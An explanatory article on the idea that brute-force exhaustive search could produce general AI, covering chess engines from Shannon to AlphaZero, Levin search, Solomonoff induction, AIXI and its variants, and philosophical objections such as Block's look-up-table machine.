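# Brute-force exhaustive search as a route to artificial general intelligence

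## Exhaustive search, and what chess programs do instead

Exhaustive search, also called brute force or enumeration, solves a problem by generating every candidate solution and checking each one. It requires no insight into the problem and doesn't prioritize promising candidates. For example, a thief can open a three-wheel bicycle lock by trying every combination from 000 to 999, which takes at most 1,000 tries.

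A recurring idea about artificial intelligence is that exhaustive search, on a big enough computer, would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of intellectual problems that people can handle. The machine would list every action open to it, every outcome of each action, every action open to it after that, and so on to the end. It would then score each ending and take the path that leads to the best one. According to this proposal, the machine would not need the human-like creativity that many people suppose AGI requires, because its list would already include whatever a creative person would have thought of.

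Creativity is usually defined as producing something both new and valuable, and Ventura and Brown use the word in much this way in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*. There is dispute over whether creativity in this sense is a kind of search, and over how far the proposal applies to open-ended problems, where nobody has fixed the possible moves, the rules or the goal in advance.

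Chess programs have never tried every possible line of play, and most of the ingenuity in them goes into avoiding the need to. People who propose exhaustive search as a route to general intelligence usually start from the false premise that computers beat the best humans at chess by trying everything. They conclude that, with enough hardware, computers could beat us at physics or novel-writing the same way.

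### Counting the paths

The search space of a problem is the set of all candidates that a search could in principle examine. When each candidate is a sequence of choices, the space is a tree. The root is the present situation, each option is a branch that splits again at the next choice, and every complete path ends in a leaf. The size of the tree depends on the branching factor $b$, which is the average number of options at each step, and the depth $d$, which is the number of steps. The first choice gives $b$ paths, the second splits each of those into $b$ more to give $b^2$, and after $d$ choices there are $b^d$. The bicycle lock has $b = 10$ and $d = 3$, so it has 1,000 combinations. A fourth wheel would make it 10,000. Because $d$ is the exponent, doubling the number of steps squares the number of paths.

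Tic-tac-toe is small enough to search completely. The first player has a choice of nine squares, the second has eight, and so on, so there are at most $9! = 362{,}880$ orders in which to fill the board. Many of these pass through the same positions. Ventura and Brown start from a crude upper bound of $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions, since each square holds an X, an O or nothing. Removing the impossible positions and counting rotations and reflections as one leaves 765. Of these, 138 are finished games: 91 wins for the first player, 44 for the second and 3 draws.

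In a game there is a complication that the bare proposal skips over. An opponent chooses half the moves, so the machine can't simply head for the best ending on the list. The standard remedy is minimax. Score each ending +1 if X wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if O wins, then work backwards from the endings. Where it is X's turn, a position is worth the highest value among its successors. Where it is O's turn, it is worth the lowest, on the assumption that O plays well. Take this position, with X to move:

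```
X | O | .
. | X | O
. | X | O
```

Three squares are empty, and there are six ways for the game to go.

| X plays | O replies | X finishes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| top right | middle left | bottom left | +1 |
| top right | bottom left | middle left | 0 |
| middle left | top right | (O has won) | −1 |
| middle left | bottom left | top right | 0 |
| bottom left | top right | (O has won) | −1 |
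| bottom left | middle left | top right | +1 |

If X plays top right, O picks the reply worth 0, so the move is worth 0. Each of X's other two moves lets O complete the right-hand column, so each is worth −1. X takes the maximum, so it plays top right and draws. The bottom-left move could lead to a win for X if O replied badly, so a machine that searched for the best ending anywhere in the tree might well choose it and lose.

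The same calculation from the empty board gives 0, a draw with correct play. Ventura and Brown note that eight ordered rules are enough to guarantee a player at least a draw, so a player can follow those rules instead of searching the whole tree.

### Shannon's estimate

Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, saw that minimax would in principle play perfect chess. Every game must end, because the rules make it a draw after enough moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon (1950) concluded in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that any position is therefore a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would know the result before the first move, so one would resign or offer a draw immediately.

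He also calculated how long an exhaustive search would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes $10^{120}$ variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division comes out nearer $10^{106}$. Storing the right move for every possible position is also impractical, because he put the number of positions at about $10^{43}$. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives $10^{47}$. Programmers have since solved checkers, a much smaller game, but not chess.

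So Shannon gave up on reaching the end of the game. His machine would look a few moves ahead, stop, and estimate who stood better. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position before anyone knows the outcome. His example was a weighted sum of the differences between the two sides:

$$f(P) = \sum_i w_i\,(n_i - n_i')$$

Here $n_i$ is White's count of some feature, $n_i'$ is Black's count of the same feature, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The weight is 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. Each badly placed pawn counts −0.5, and each available legal move counts 0.1. The king's weight is 200, which makes losing it worse than losing everything else combined. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough guesses, and he thought that probably any principle of this sort would fail in particular positions. An evaluation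 function expresses human chess experience as arithmetic, so a program that uses one no longer relies on enumeration alone.

Shannon described two designs for a program that can look only a few moves ahead. A Type A program examines every variation to a fixed depth and applies the evaluation function there. Looking ahead three moves by each side takes about $10^9$ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each, and the program still plays weakly. It is also prone to stopping in the middle of an exchange, when one side is a queen up only because the other has not yet recaptured. A Type B program follows forcing lines until the position is stable, and uses a second rule to decide which moves to examine. Shannon had human play in mind for this design. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered a total of 44 positions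 before choosing a move.

Type B is an early design for guided search, which uses rules, scores or a learned model to choose which candidates to examine. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put Type A ahead. Selective programs of this kind sometimes discard a move that matters. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that the machine Belle convincingly beat one of the last selective programs in a championship playoff, and cites this as evidence that deeper search can more than make up for missing knowledge. The program Blitz at first discarded some moves in every position, and the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its successor, Cray Blitz, ran on a supercomputer and won the world computer championship in 1983.

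The popular picture probably comes from this history. For a couple of decades, examining more positions was the better approach. But the programs that won this way still stopped searching far short of the end of the game, and they relied on a trick for skipping most of the tree without changing the result.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Pruning means discarding whole groups of candidates without examining each one. Alpha-beta pruning does this without ever changing the answer. The tic-tac-toe position above can show how.

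Suppose the program has calculated that X's top-right move is worth 0. It turns to middle left, and the first reply it tries is O in the top right, which wins for O. Middle left is therefore worth −1 at most. X already has a better move, so the program skips the other reply. The same thing happens with bottom left. The program has examined four endings instead of six and arrived at the same move.

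The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves, and the worst order saves nothing. If the program had begun with O's weak reply to bottom left, it would have found a win for X, which rules nothing out, and it would have had to look at the other reply as well. Ideally, the program always tries the best move first. It must still consider every reply to the move it means to play, but it needs only one strong reply to reject each alternative. It therefore examines every move at only about every other level, and the number of endings it must check falls from $b^d$ to roughly $b^{d/2}$. With 30 moves to choose from and six half-moves of lookahead (a half-move is one move by one player), 729 million endings shrink to tens of thousands. The program can therefore search twice as deep with the same effort.

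Ordering moves well takes chess knowledge, or at least a substitute that takes little computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a 2016 computer chess champion, ordered them. It used a shallow search to rank moves for a deeper one, along with rules of thumb about captures and about moves that had worked elsewhere in the tree. Stockfish also pruned in ways that could miss the best move. It searched unpromising moves less deeply and searched further after checks. It also discarded some lines on the assumption that making a move is better than passing, which is true except in certain endgames.

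None of this brings the whole game within reach. Even perfect alpha-beta pruning would cut Shannon's $10^{120}$ only to about $10^{60}$.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, remains the standard example of brute force. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put its speed at 200 million positions a second, compared with two for the human.

At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 30 options at each turn, that is enough to enumerate every line to a depth of about seven half-moves, which a strong club player can sometimes match in a forcing line. Alpha-beta pruning with ideal move ordering would extend the depth to almost fourteen. Deep Blue typically reached about twelve, and searched forcing lines much further. It still could not determine who would win at that depth, so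 it scored positions with an evaluation function that its programmers had tuned by hand with help from grandmasters. It used a prepared book of moves for the opening.

Deep Blue relied on brute force compared with Kasparov, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, sees the match as a triumph of massive search. But the term is wrong for Deep Blue's method, because the program did not search exhaustively. Thirty-six billion positions are less than one part in $10^{32}$ of Shannon's total, and pruning and the evaluation function made it unnecessary to search the rest.

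### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero took selection much further. It used a neural network in place of a handcrafted evaluation function and rules of thumb for ordering moves. The network took in a position and put out a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. It started from random settings and learned by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

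During a game, the network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far, and that it has not yet tried often. It therefore spends most of its search on promising lines and almost none on hopeless ones. The program also averages the network's estimates over a whole branch, whereas minimax passes a single value up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel out, while minimax carries the largest error up to the root.

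In their first match, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 70 million. A fuller test followed the next year, with three hours per player per game and extra time for each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero still won more games than it lost with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which meant it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

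These ratios somewhat overstate how much less computation AlphaZero needed. Evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up handcrafted terms, and the two programs ran on different hardware, so searching a thousandth of the positions does not mean doing a thousandth of the computation. The ratios also leave out training. AlphaZero could ignore most moves during a game because it had already learned which ones to ignore by playing tens of millions of games, though these were still a tiny fraction of all possible games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives rough figures for the number of moves searched per decision: hundreds for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero, and tens of millions for a traditional engine.

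Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search and in 2020 adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, while Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, still uses network-guided tree search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, so the engine that examines more positions is currently the stronger. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At the other extreme, DeepMind has trained a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, choosing its move directly from the board. Learned judgement and raw search can substitute for each other over a wide range, and the strongest engines use a lot of both.

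### What chess gives a search

Every program described so far, from Shannon's sketch onwards, depends on features that come with the game and that a programmer gets for nothing.

The rules of chess never change, and both players know them. The moves are finite, and a program can list them. Shannon's design has a subroutine that does this for any position, and AlphaZero's network has a fixed set of 4,672 outputs that covers every possible chess move. Every game must end. Unlike card games or backgammon, chess has no hidden information or chance, so a program can always be given the exact position.

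A chess program can also simulate moves perfectly. To work out what the board will look like after a knight takes a pawn, it updates a few numbers in memory. This takes very little computation, damages nothing and is never wrong. Although AlphaZero learned much on its own, Silver and colleagues gave it the exact rules, which it used to generate the positions in its search and to score finished games. A chemist who wants to know what the next step will produce has to run an experiment or rely on an approximate model.

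Finally, the result is unambiguous, and a few lines of code can recognise checkmate. A procedure that reliably checks whether a finished candidate is a solution is called a verifier. Exhaustive search is useless without one, because a machine that has listed every possibility still has to pick out the solutions.

Shannon thought chess was an ideal place to start because both the permitted moves and the goal are sharply defined. He hoped that work on it would help with other problems, such as designing electrical filters, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. He recognised that solutions to these problems vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. This is no great obstacle in filter design, because an engineer can calculate how a proposed circuit will behave and compare it with the specification. But before a program could search for a good orchestration of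 a melody, somebody would have to decide what counts as a move and how to score the result.

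## The case that enumeration would be enough in principle

The best argument for exhaustive search requires only a solution that somebody could write down and a verifier that recognises it, not a list of legal moves. A proof, a novel, a chemical formula and an orchestral score are all finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. A machine can list such strings in order, starting with every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on. Every string has a finite position in this list. With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, "cat" comes 2,074th, and *Hamlet* comes vastly later. A machine that works through the list and tests each entry will eventually reach any solution there is, without needing any insight into the problem.

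The argument gets stronger when the machine lists programs instead of texts. A program is also a finite string, so the list contains every procedure a computer could carry out. If human thinking is such a procedure, the list includes a program that does chemistry as well as the best chemist. Some philosophers and physicists deny that human thinking is computable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) answers that the part of the world that matters to people seems mostly computable, and that the best-known argument to the contrary, by the physicist Roger Penrose, has loopholes.

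Generate-and-test attracts people because it replaces an ability nobody can explain in detail, such as how a chemist gets a good idea, with a loop that a beginner could program. It also seems to apply to every problem. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that in theory any problem can be framed as a search, even one without clear rules or goals, because a machine can also search for rules that fit the data. Only computing power appears to be missing, and since it has grown for decades, general intelligence can seem achievable just by waiting for faster computers.

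Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He wanted a definition of general intelligence so precise that only the computing would remain. The formal versions of the enumeration argument grew out of attempts like this.

### Levin's universal search

A machine can't run each program on the list to its end before starting the next, because some programs never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, which is known as the halting problem. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that avoids this problem by running all the programs side by side and giving the shorter ones more time.

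The search proceeds in phases. In phase $k$, the machine runs every program $p$ whose length $\ell(p)$ is at most $k$ bits for $2^{k-\ell(p)}$ steps and tests its output. A program's running time therefore doubles with each new phase and halves with each extra bit of length. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, so phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. In phase 30 it gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ steps, which is enough. By the end of that phase, the machine has used at most about $2^{31}$ (two billion) steps. In general, if some program of length $\ell$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, Levin's search takes at most a small multiple of $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps.

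The factor $2^\ell$ depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. So for any problem with checkable answers, Levin's search is as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. But for a program of only 100 bits, about 13 typed characters, that constant is over $10^{30}$.

Levin's search is still enumeration rather than guided search. It gives priority to short programs, but the order is the same for every problem and does not depend on any information about where a particular solution might be.

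### Solomonoff's prior

Many problems don't come with a check that a machine can run on the spot. Someone crossing a frozen lake has to predict whether the ice will hold, and finds out afterwards. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict by enumeration: take every program that could have produced the observations so far, and let each one vote on what comes next. For a string of observations $x$,

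$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of writing $p$ by tossing a coin for each bit. Comparing $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$ gives a prediction of the next symbol.

Suppose the observations are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^6 = 64$ times the weight of the longer, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 64/65. If a 0 arrives, the longer program no longer fits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects this reasoning with Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and Epicurus' principle, which keeps every explanation that fits.

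If a deterministic program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions over the infinite future is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) takes this bound from earlier work. Nobody has to think of the right theory, because it is on the list from the start and gains weight as other theories make wrong predictions.

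*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that no computer can calculate $M$ because of the halting problem, so the method is an idealisation of learning with unbounded computation.

### AIXI

An agent has to act as well as predict. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with a lookahead much like the one in chess programs, and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. The agent's environment is some program, but the agent starts without knowing which one. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, put the agent's rule for choosing an action into one line. For an agent that plans its next two actions, the rule comes to

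$$\arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{e}\,\max_{a'}\,\sum_{e'}\,(r + r')\,W(h\,a\,e\,a'\,e'), \qquad W(z) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } z} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $e$ is the observation and reward that follow action $a$, and the primes mark the second step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. $W$ is the total weight of all programs that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far and would then produce one particular future. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the past contribute nothing to $W$. The bracket $(r + r')$ is the total reward in that future. The sums over $e$ and $e'$ cover everything the environment might do at each step, $\max$ picks the best second action, and $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan. Each further step of lookahead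 adds another $\max$ and another sum.

This is minimax, except that AIXI averages over replies according to their weights instead of assuming the worst one. AIXI also starts without the rules. In Hutter's chess example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for a win without illegal moves and nothing otherwise, and it would have to work out from that reward which moves are legal.

The formula can be applied to a box with two buttons, A and B, where the agent gets two presses in total. This example again assumes that there are only two programs. In both, A always gives a reward of 2. In the first, which is 2 bits long and has weight 1/4, B gives no reward. In the second, which is 3 bits long and has weight 1/8, B gives a reward of 5.

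| First press | Payout | Programs still possible | Best second press | Total payout × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | both (3/8) | A | 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 |
| B | 0 | the first (1/4) | A | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| B | 5 | the second (1/8) | B | 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 |

Pressing A first is worth 1.5. Pressing B first is worth 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75, so AIXI presses B. With only one press left, it would choose A, which is then worth 0.75, compared with 0.625 for B. B's extra value when pressed first comes from what the agent learns by pressing it. The agent experiments here because doing so gives a higher total, not because anyone programmed it to be curious.

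The real AIXI does this for every program, every sequence of actions and every sequence of observations up to its horizon. All the enumeration takes place inside the calculation, not in the world, and the calculation would have to simulate futures that the agent could never live through. Hutter imagines an agent that sees through a camera and draws on a screen, with around $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of input and output at each step and a life of perhaps $2^{32}$ steps.

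### A version that a computer could run

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's prior, which is itself incomputable. A computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right one, but it could never determine whether they had settled. So no computer, however powerful, could run AIXI itself, and building general intelligence by enumeration would require something weaker.

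Hutter first considers capping the length and running time of the environment programs. He rejects this because the capped agent would be guaranteed to beat only other agents that search by brute force, and a brute-force minimax player with a reasonable amount of time plays chess very badly. He instead enumerates programs that are complete agents, which can use any method, including pruning, evaluation functions and methods nobody has thought of yet.

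The result is AIXI*tl*, where $t$ is the time each program gets per step and $l$ is its maximum length. Every program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects to earn. A worthless program could win by exaggerating, so Hutter requires a proof that it never overrates itself. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Write down every string up to a chosen length and read each one as a mathematical proof. Keep the programs for which some string proves that the program never overstates its expected reward.
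2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs for time $t$. A program that fails to answer in time gets a claim of zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observe what happens, and repeat step 3.

Each step takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, the length of a two-line email, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

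A theorem guarantees that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within its limits, measured by the reward each program can be proven to earn. Hutter concludes that if a machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXI*tl* will also outperform human intelligence, given more time by a very large constant factor. He compares the method to monkeys at typewriters, and says its blind search is slower than human thinking but its output is no worse.

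That goes a little further than the theorem, which doesn't cover a program that acts well but cannot prove its estimates within the length allowed. Hutter admits that such programs may exist. Most human experts would fail the same test. A doctor can diagnose well without being able to prove a lower bound on the patient's expected health.

If AIXI*tl* played strong chess, it would be because some program on its list had a good evaluation function and skipped unpromising lines. Enumeration means that people don't have to invent that program, but the program itself might be as selective as AlphaZero, and possibly as creative as a person.

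The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought AIXI to a wider audience in 2014, in an article for The Conversation on possible routes to superintelligence. One route was "brute force", by which he mostly meant heavy use of genetic algorithms, programs that improve candidates by mutation and selection. He thought that a great deal of hardware could partly replace mathematical insight, and he disliked the route because it could succeed without anyone understanding what they had built. He gave AIXI as an example of code that would produce a superintelligent agent if it had a ridiculous amount of computing power. He added that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent would destroy the world, but that thankfully the computing power needed was physically impossible. This description fits AIXI*tl* better, since AIXI isn't code that any computer could finish running. His example supports the claim that enumeration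 would be enough in principle, though he rejects enumeration as a practical plan in the same paragraph.

### What an approximation has learned

Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical approximation to AIXI by replacing both of its infinite or near-infinite parts. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero later did, instead of listing every future. For learning, they replaced the list of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next bit from at most the last 96 bits. The models could share most of their calculations, so the program could average over the whole family efficiently.

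The agent learned to solve eight small problems almost optimally without being told the rules. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other, and the agent can take a small penalty to listen for the tiger, which correctly reveals its location 85% of the time. Others included small mazes, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a version of poker with three cards. On every problem where the comparison was possible, the agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could not see the whole maze, but the best possible score for that game is unknown.

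In tic-tac-toe the agent got −3 for playing on an occupied square, 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and −2 for a loss. It needed 500,000 turns against an opponent that moved at random to master the game. It then sampled 2,500 futures for each move, which took about four seconds on a workstation of the time. A full nine-move lookahead, with no rules to exclude any futures, would have had to cover about $10^{47}$ of them.

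These results are impressive for a program that starts from nothing, and Veness and colleagues offer them as evidence that the theory can guide practical design. But they are weak evidence for exhaustive search, because the program worked only after its designers removed the exhaustive parts. The designers also had to make the agent take random actions while it learned, because it could not look far enough ahead for the formula to give experiments a high enough value. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes approximations of AIXI as still impractical, but takes them as a sign that performance would keep improving with more computation and data.

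### The choice of machine

All the weights in AIXI depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. A task that takes 20 bits on one universal machine might take 2,000 on another. This does little harm to prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed-length translator, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes.

Many researchers hoped for a similar result about AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a conjecture that AIXI would almost surely end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved it by finding the first counterexamples, and Leike and Hutter then showed how badly AIXI can perform with a poor choice of machine.

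The main construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. It uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. On a suitably chosen universal machine, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs all the normal ones by 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment makes the same predictions as the normal ones, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI calculates that doing anything else is worth less than $\varepsilon$. It will therefore do nothing forever, provided that doing nothing is worth more than $\varepsilon$.

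With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from idleness would never find out that it could have had 1, because it sees only the results of what it does. A prediction machine can't get stuck like this, since the data it receives don't depend on its predictions.

Leike and Hutter found another machine on which an AIXI with a finite lifetime rates all actions equally, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from the following year, adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from acting, so the computable version can fail too.

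Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One proposal is to accept only machines that short programs can translate to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. This rule might not exclude much anyway, because with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits on the dogmatic machine.

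*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a newer answer by tying the prior to what is accessible from a given state of information. It proves that a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This is a good defence of Solomonoff's method, but the theorem is about prediction, whereas the dogmatic prior depends on an agent choosing what it observes.

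Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that approaches optimal reward on average, whichever machine it uses. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Some mistakes are also permanent. Hutter had already described two environments in which one first action leads to reward forever and the other leads to none forever. The good action in one environment is the bad action in the other, so no agent can do well in both. An exhaustive list contains both environments, but the agent can't learn from the list which one it is in.

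So AIXI still relies on assumptions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "nearly parameter-free", and the exception is how much weight the agent gives each possible world. Listing the worlds takes no knowledge of the actual one, but a bad choice of weights can ruin the agent.

### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment are two separate machines that exchange symbols but cannot access each other's working memory. A real machine is part of the world and runs on hardware that the world can break. AIXI cannot represent this accurately, because every environment on its list is computable and so cannot contain AIXI, which is not computable.

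Bennett calls this picture "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. He argues that what a program achieves depends on the hardware that turns its output into behaviour and on the surroundings that determine whether the behaviour succeeds, so it makes no sense to call the software intelligent on its own. He regards the choice of reference machine as a choice of body, which makes the dependence on that machine one sign of this problem.

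Hutter replies in part that a robot rewarded for doing its job will earn less as its parts wear out, so it has a reason to maintain itself. But he concedes that this fails when the damage is sudden. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out and then stop for good, with no chance to learn. He concludes that a robot must have some survival skills built in.

Some programs on AIXI's list stop producing observations partway through, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines what follows if the agent treats the possibility that its observations will stop as a chance of dying. This helps AIXI represent the danger, but an agent can't learn about its own death by trial and error, so AIXI would again depend on having the right prior.

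This objection does not affect Levin's search, which answers a fixed question and needs no model of itself. It does not matter for a machine that only prints proofs or chemical formulas, but it becomes serious when the machine has to act in the world for itself.

### Whether such a machine would be intelligent

Even if enumeration produced all the right behaviour, it might not amount to intelligence. The best-known example is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It is designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. A judge can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so Block imagined programmers writing out every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever the judge types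 something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line.

The machine would pass the test. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all its apparent intelligence belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. This counts against the view that a big enough list can replace thinking. Building the machine also still requires a verifier, because somebody has to sort the sensible conversations from the nonsense.

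*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects this conclusion, arguing that the fault is in the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner workings. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a different reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He accepts that the table is finite and would work, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge types 1,000 characters from a set of 30, there are about $10^{1477}$ possible inputs, and doubling the number of characters squares that figure. Aaronson suggests asking whether a machine could pass the test with resources that grow only polynomially, so that doubling the length would multiply the resources needed by some fixed factor. People manage long conversations with a brain of fixed size, so on this view the difference between a person and Block's machine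 is efficiency, and it is large enough to explain why we would call only the person intelligent.

A well-known formal definition goes the other way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

where $\nu$ runs over computable environments, $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of each, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that the agent can expect there. The definition counts only results. AIXI gets the highest possible score, provided it uses the same reference machine as the test.

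A look-up table can come as close to that score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this by storing AIXI's first $k$ actions in a table and letting the agent act arbitrarily afterwards. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so a large enough $k$ makes the rewards after step $k$ negligible. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, and the environment can respond in only two ways at each step, a table with 1,023 entries covers ten steps and comes within a thousandth of AIXI's score. Nobody could fill in the table in general, since AIXI is incomputable, but the table exists. By this definition, something very like Block's machine is almost as intelligent as an agent can be.

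Other definitions of intelligence include efficiency. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. By Wang's standard, AIXI*tl* would do badly even if its answers were excellent, because it takes $2^l$ times as long on each step as the best program on its list. Someone who only wants the answers might not care whether the machine counts as intelligent, but would still need enough computing power to run the search.

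## The case that creativity is itself guided search

The chess master who considered 44 positions before moving was also searching, but very selectively. Some researchers think all creative thinking works this way: a chemist or a composer generates candidates, tests them and keeps the good ones, and differs from a brute-force machine mainly in examining fewer bad candidates. If so, a creative machine would need a search guided as well as hers, but not an exhaustive list or a special faculty of creativity.

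### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, took classes at Stanford from the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) taught heuristics, rules of thumb for finding solutions. Newell's long-time collaborator Herbert Simon recalls in a memoir on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024) that Newell came away convinced that people could study discovery scientifically and that heuristic, "the art of guided search", played a key role in creative thinking.

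Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived theorems from a few axioms. One axiom is "(p or p) implies p", and the rules allow any expression to replace p throughout. Suppose the program has to prove "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". It compares this target with the axiom and finds that replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". In the book, "p implies q" is defined as "not-p or q", so this result is equivalent to the target and the proof is complete. The program used the target to find the right substitution, so it didn't have to try the others.

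When no axiom matched, the program worked backwards. If the goal was to prove B and the program already had a theorem of the form "A implies B", proving A became the new goal.

Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted the Logic Theorist with what they called the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who would eventually type every book in the British Museum. The algorithm starts from the axioms, derives everything that follows in one step, then in two, and continues until it reaches the target theorem. It will eventually prove any provable statement, whereas the Logic Theorist sometimes gave up.

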